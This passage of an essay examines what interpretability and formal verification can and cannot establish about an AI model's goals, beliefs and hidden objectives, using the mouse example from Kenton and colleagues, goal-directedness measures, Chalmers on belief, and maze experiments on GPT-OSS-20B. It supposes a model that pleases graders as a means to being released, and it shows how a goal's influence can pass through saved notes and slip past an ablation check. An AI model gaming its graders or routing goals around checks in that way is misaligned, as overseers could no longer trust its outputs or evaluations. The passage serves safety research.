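A proof removes the uncertainty of sampling, but it can't correct a mistake in the claim. If a developer declares that the earlier network's trigger is always off, a verifier will correctly prove that the goal has no effect. For a language model, the declared inputs might be a list of prompts, a region around an embedding or the activations of sampled paraphrases, and none of these is the same as everything users might type.

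The choice of component matters just as much. In the earlier example of a goal stored in three matching copies, separate proofs about each copy would all be correct but would not reveal the goal's influence.

The researcher's label for a direction in the residual stream is the only part of the claim that a verifier does not check. The verifier receives the direction as a list of numbers, so its result would be the same whether the researcher called the direction "pleasing the grader" or "mentions a school". Evidence for the label still comes from tests on samples. A proof that the direction never affects the output is therefore only as good a reason to trust the model as the evidence that the direction represents the goal of pleasing the grader.

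## Safety claims that none of these formalisms can state

A direction in the residual stream might represent the goal of pleasing the grader, or just a habit of writing the sort of answer graders happen to like. Interventions inside the network can't fully determine which, because the two differ in what the model would do if graders' preferences changed.

This is not the difficulty that verifiers face. "No five-token trigger forces this answer" is very hard to check, but a researcher can write it down exactly and would recognise a counterexample. The same is true of "this component never affects the output" and of any claim about the 10¹⁷ paths in GPT-2 small, because all of these are about inputs, components and replacement values. Other safety claims involve things that appear nowhere in the computational graph, so a researcher has to add something before stating them:

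| Claim | What the graph lacks | What a researcher has to add |
|---|---|---|
| This is a goal | The effects of the model's actions | A causal model of the environment, with changes to it |
| There is no other goal | A list of everything that could be a goal | A limited class of goals and of ways to encode them |
| The model could not be made to do this | Other weights | A set of permitted weight changes |
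| Training produced this goal | Other training runs | A causal model of training |
| The model believes this | The difference between believing, wanting and supposing | A theory of which causal roles count as belief |

### Goals and changes to the environment

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines an agent as, roughly, a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

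Their main example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, compared with 0.3 if it chooses left. A mouse that wants cheese and a mouse with a habit of going right will both choose right, so nobody can tell them apart by watching them. If the cheese is instead on the left with probability 0.9, a mouse that wants cheese and learns of the change will switch to the left, while the mouse with the habit will keep going right.

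The mouse must have a chance to learn about the change. Kenton and colleagues therefore distinguish changing an outcome in one round from changing the rule that produces outcomes in every round. The interventions in earlier sections all replace values during a single run.

The same approach can distinguish what the mouse wants from what it uses to get it. Suppose finding cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in how slippery the ice is, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.

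A developer could treat the grader the same way, by telling the model that graders now prefer short answers and checking whether its answers get shorter. The model might adapt to anyone's preferences, so the developer should also test a preference from someone who doesn't grade it. If the model adapts only to graders, the developer could add that grades no longer affect which models the company releases. If the model then stops adapting, it was probably pursuing good grades as a means to being released.

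Each of these tests changes only the prompt, and a researcher can describe the result as an ordinary change in the output. The change counts as evidence of a goal because shorter answers would now earn better grades. The grade is not a node in the network, so the researcher has to add it to the causal model, and the result depends on which other variables they add. Kenton and colleagues point out that their method can label a means as the thing an agent values if the causal model leaves out the real end. Without a variable for release, for example, good grades would look like the model's final goal.

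MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give a score instead of a yes or no. It measures how much better than chance one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given goal, at whatever level of competence fits best. If the cheese is equally likely to be on either side and a mouse goes towards it 80% of the time, then

score = 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19

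A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69 for goal-directedness, and so does one that always avoids it, because the cheese's location predicts their moves equally well. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, as does any system for a goal it cannot affect. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a measure that accounts for ability. It compares a model's performance with what the model could achieve by fully using its capabilities, so a weak model that uses them fully still counts as fully goal-directed. Neither measure uses activations, so two networks that behave identically get the same score even if they work differently inside.

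In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked at both behaviour and activations. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model, find its way to a goal square in small mazes. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key first. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. They suspect the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

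A probe could read the rough location of the goal square from the model's activations. But in preliminary experiments, patching a single layer at the tokens where the probe was trained didn't change the model's moves. Patching changed them only when it was applied across all layers at once, and only at certain other tokens. So there was evidence about what the model pursued and about where goal information was readable, but none connecting the two at a single site.

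*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no test of this sort measures an objective property of a system. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and the same behaviour fits all three. The environment also partly determines what the goal is. A mouse may respond only to yellow things, and we say it is looking for cheese because cheese is the yellow thing in its maze.

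They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier couldn't tell from the weights which task a network had learned. This fits their view that networks can realise the same goal in many ways. But one could presumably tell the two groups apart by running the networks on both tasks, so the result doesn't show that there is no fact about a network's goal.

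Their point about competing descriptions is more serious, but further changes to the environment can rule out alternatives one at a time. Putting yellow soap in the maze tests whether the mouse is seeking cheese or yellow things, and feeding the mouse beforehand tests whether it is seeking cheese or relief from hunger. A claim about a goal should therefore come with a list of the alternatives the tests have ruled out.

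*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) offers a rival account, in which a researcher looks for a consistent way to interpret a machine's internal states as beliefs about a hidden world that it acts on. The machine's origin and actual environment don't matter. This account is very permissive, because even a machine with no outputs can count as acting on a world that exists only in the interpretation.

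### Goals that nobody has named

A developer who has ruled out one goal in a model still has to worry about others. The claim that the model has no other goal covers every high-level variable that anyone could define, including ones nobody has thought of. A causal abstraction starts from a fixed list of variables, so the developer can't use it to express this claim.

A researcher who allows every variable and every alignment map could never conclude that a network has no grader-pleasing variable. Suppose a model adds numbers correctly. One algorithm for this task computes the sum. Another predicts which answer a knowledgeable grader would mark highest, stores it in a variable W, and outputs W. The two algorithms always give the same answer, so under the assumptions of Sutter and colleagues' theorem, some alignment map matches each of them to the network. The researcher could therefore find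 a variable like W in almost any network that does the task.

Allowing only linear maps doesn't solve the problem. In any useful model, some directions affect the output, so the researcher would have to show that none of them is a goal. That again requires changing the environment.

One can also limit the goals. MacDermott and colleagues extend their score to a class of goals by using whichever one predicts the behaviour best, so a low score means that no goal in the class predicts it well. However, the score depends heavily on the class. Suppose a mouse always goes right, while the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. The mouse scores 0 for wanting cheese and 0.69 for wanting to be on the right. If the class includes every goal that rewards particular actions in particular situations, any mouse that follows a fixed rule gets the maximum score, because one of those goals rewards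 exactly what it does.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) proposes a measure that doesn't require naming a goal. It takes two ways of drawing policies at random, one of which favours goal-directed policies more than the other, and divides a given policy's probability under the first by its probability under the second. A high ratio suggests that the system is pursuing a goal, but doesn't identify which one.

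A developer can affirm only that no goal on a stated list, encoded in one of several stated ways, affected the output in the cases they tested. If a reviewer proposes a goal that isn't on the list, the developer can test for that one too.

### Other weights and other training runs

The interventions described so far leave the weights alone. "The model could not be made to do this" may be a claim about prompts, in which case the earlier methods apply. But a developer who is about to publish a model's weights also needs to know whether someone could bring out the behaviour by changing them. The claim is then

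for every θ in W and every x in X: the output N_θ(x) is safe

where θ is a setting of all the weights and W is the set of settings that the claim covers. The researcher has to specify W. If it includes every possible setting, the claim is false for anything the architecture can do, because someone could simply overwrite the weights with those of a harmful model.

Even a tiny W makes the problem harder. Wurm considers networks whose nodes only add up their weighted inputs. The usual verification questions about these networks can be answered efficiently if the weights are fixed. If each weight can vary within a small interval, deciding whether some combination of weights and input produces a given kind of output is ∃ℝ-complete, which means it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. This holds even if the width of the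 intervals shrinks as any chosen inverse power of the number of weights. For ReLU networks, deciding whether every combination is safe is complete for the complementary class ∀ℝ.

The difficulty comes from multiplying unknowns together. With a fixed weight, a node might compute 3x, where only x is unknown. If the weight can vary, the node computes wx, a product of two unknowns, and later layers multiply that by more unknown weights. Suppose a network fails only if two of its weights satisfy ab = 1 and a + a = b. The only positive solution is a = 1/√2, which is irrational. This problem never arises for a ReLU network with rational weights and bounds when only the inputs vary, because if a counterexample exists, there is one with rational inputs.

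Many verifiers translate a network into linear conditions and yes-or-no choices. Wurm shows that no such translation can stay a manageable size when the weights vary, unless ∃ℝ equals NP. The proof uses weights that appear in more than one place, and it is not known whether the result holds without this sharing. Transformers share weights, since they apply the same ones at every token position. In practice, describing W may be an even bigger obstacle, because the weights that someone can reach by fine-tuning depend on the data, the number of steps and the training method, and don't form a neat set of intervals.

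The claim that training produced a particular goal is a comparison between the actual training run and others, so the researcher has to add variables for the training data and rewards and test them by retraining. Kenton and colleagues use a thermostat to show why it matters whether the analysis includes the process that created a system. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, an existing thermostat wouldn't adapt, so it isn't an agent by their definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same is generally true of policies learned by reinforcement learning, because the policy stops changing when training ends.

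Retraining alone can't show that the original model has a goal. Suppose a developer retrains a model, rewarding short answers instead of long ones, and the new model writes short answers. This shows that the training process adapts to the grader, but the original model may have learned only to write long answers. To support the claim that it has a goal, the developer has to find the goal in the original model by changing its environment, then show that models trained without the original reward lack it. Each comparison requires at least one new training run, and probably several, because the random starting weights can also affect what a model learns.

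### Beliefs

The claim that a model believes the server is down goes beyond the claim that a direction in the model carries this information. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) treats belief as a propositional attitude, which is a stance, such as believing or wanting, towards something that can be true or false. Finding the concepts active in a model doesn't show which proposition it represents, since "kill" and "humans" could both be active for either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if we found that the model represents "the server is down", it might believe this, want it, or suppose it for the sake of argument.

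A single interchange intervention often can't show whether a model believes that a server is down, wants it to be down, or is only supposing that it is. If swapping in the representation makes the model write about a server failure, all three readings fit. They differ in what the model does elsewhere. A model that believes the server is down should use another one, a model that wants it down may try to switch it off, and a model that is only supposing should drop the idea once the hypothetical question is over. Even then, one action can fit several combinations of attitudes. A model might restart a server because it thinks the server is down and wants it working, or because it thinks the server is working and wants to disrupt it.

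According to Chalmers, most theories of what mental states represent rely on both the information a state carries and how the system uses it. Probes mainly test for information. Millière and Buckner point out in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (2024) that the ripples in a pond also carry information about any block letters thrown into it, but the pond doesn't represent the letters.

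Interventions test whether a model uses a representation, but the results can be inconsistent. Chalmers discusses an experiment in which researchers edited the language model GPT-J to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, yet it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with the tower's name. Someone who believed the tower was in Rome would presumably do both.

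A researcher could include beliefs and desires as variables in a causal abstraction, with the rule that the model does whatever would satisfy its desires if its beliefs were true. They could then test whether the network follows this rule. They would still need a theory of which causal roles are enough for a belief, and Chalmers concedes that no complete theory exists. Current methods are also better suited to beliefs than to desires, because researchers need examples with known answers to train a probe, and they have these for the positions of pieces on a game board but not for the model's desires.

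The maze experiment shows why researchers need to study beliefs and goals together. On average, 57.9% of the model's suboptimal moves would have been optimal in the maze the probe decoded from its activations. So the model may often have been pursuing the goal with mistaken beliefs about the maze. But some suboptimal moves would be optimal in the decoded maze by chance, especially in open mazes where several moves are equally good, so this figure is hard to interpret without a baseline.

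Chalmers argues that researchers can use broad notions of belief and desire that don't require a mind, in reply to the objection that AI systems can't believe or want anything because they have no minds. He suggests that even a thermostat represents the current temperature and has the goal of reaching another. This is a good reply for safety purposes, because a developer mainly needs attitudes that predict what the model will do. But it requires very little of a system that has a goal. The thermostat has a goal by Chalmers' standard but isn't an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition, because it would keep switching on the rewired heater in a cold room. A developer who says that a model has no harmful goals should specify which standard they mean.

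### Long runs with tools and memory

A model that works for hours with tools is a borderline case. Its outputs change files and websites, which then change its later inputs, and a computational graph can't contain such a loop. Geiger and colleagues mention a common remedy, unrolling the loop through time, which for a language model means giving each step its own copy of the network. The unrolled graph is complete if the model reads only the prompt and its own earlier text, but when it uses tools, some of the edges between steps pass through the outside world, which nobody has a graph of.

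A goal can affect a model's later output through a note saved outside the network. Suppose that at step 1 the goal signal g is 1, and the model saves a note m that equals g. At step 2, the output is r + m, where r does not depend on g. Setting g to 0 at step 1 lowers the step 2 output by 1, but setting it to 0 at step 2 changes nothing because the note has already been saved. A researcher who ablates the goal signal only while the model writes its final answer would miss the goal's influence.

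In a sealed test environment, the researcher can restore a saved state and rerun everything after the intervention. The researcher usually can't do this when a live website or a human colleague is involved, just as doctors can't observe one patient both with and without a drug.

If changing a component never changes the model's next action, whatever has happened so far, then it changes no action in an entire run. We don't need to know how the outside world will respond to conclude this, provided that it responds only to the model's actions and any random events turn out the same way. The first action is the same with and without the change, so the world's response is the same, so the second action is the same, and so on to the end of the run.

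This argument works only if the claim is exact and covers every history the world could produce. If the component makes even a small difference at some step, its effect on the whole run depends on how the world reacts. A one-character change is usually harmless in an essay, but in a command it could delete the wrong folder.

Other agents make this harder still. Rajcic and Søgaard describe two mice that compete for the same cheese, so the best move for each depends on what the other will do. Unrolling can handle messages that agents send each other in turn. But to test the agents' goals, a researcher has to ask how each agent's policy would respond to a change in the other's, which creates a loop between the policies. Kenton and colleagues allow such loops in their causal models, but there may then be several stable combinations of policies, or none, so a change to one agent need not have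 a single effect on the other.
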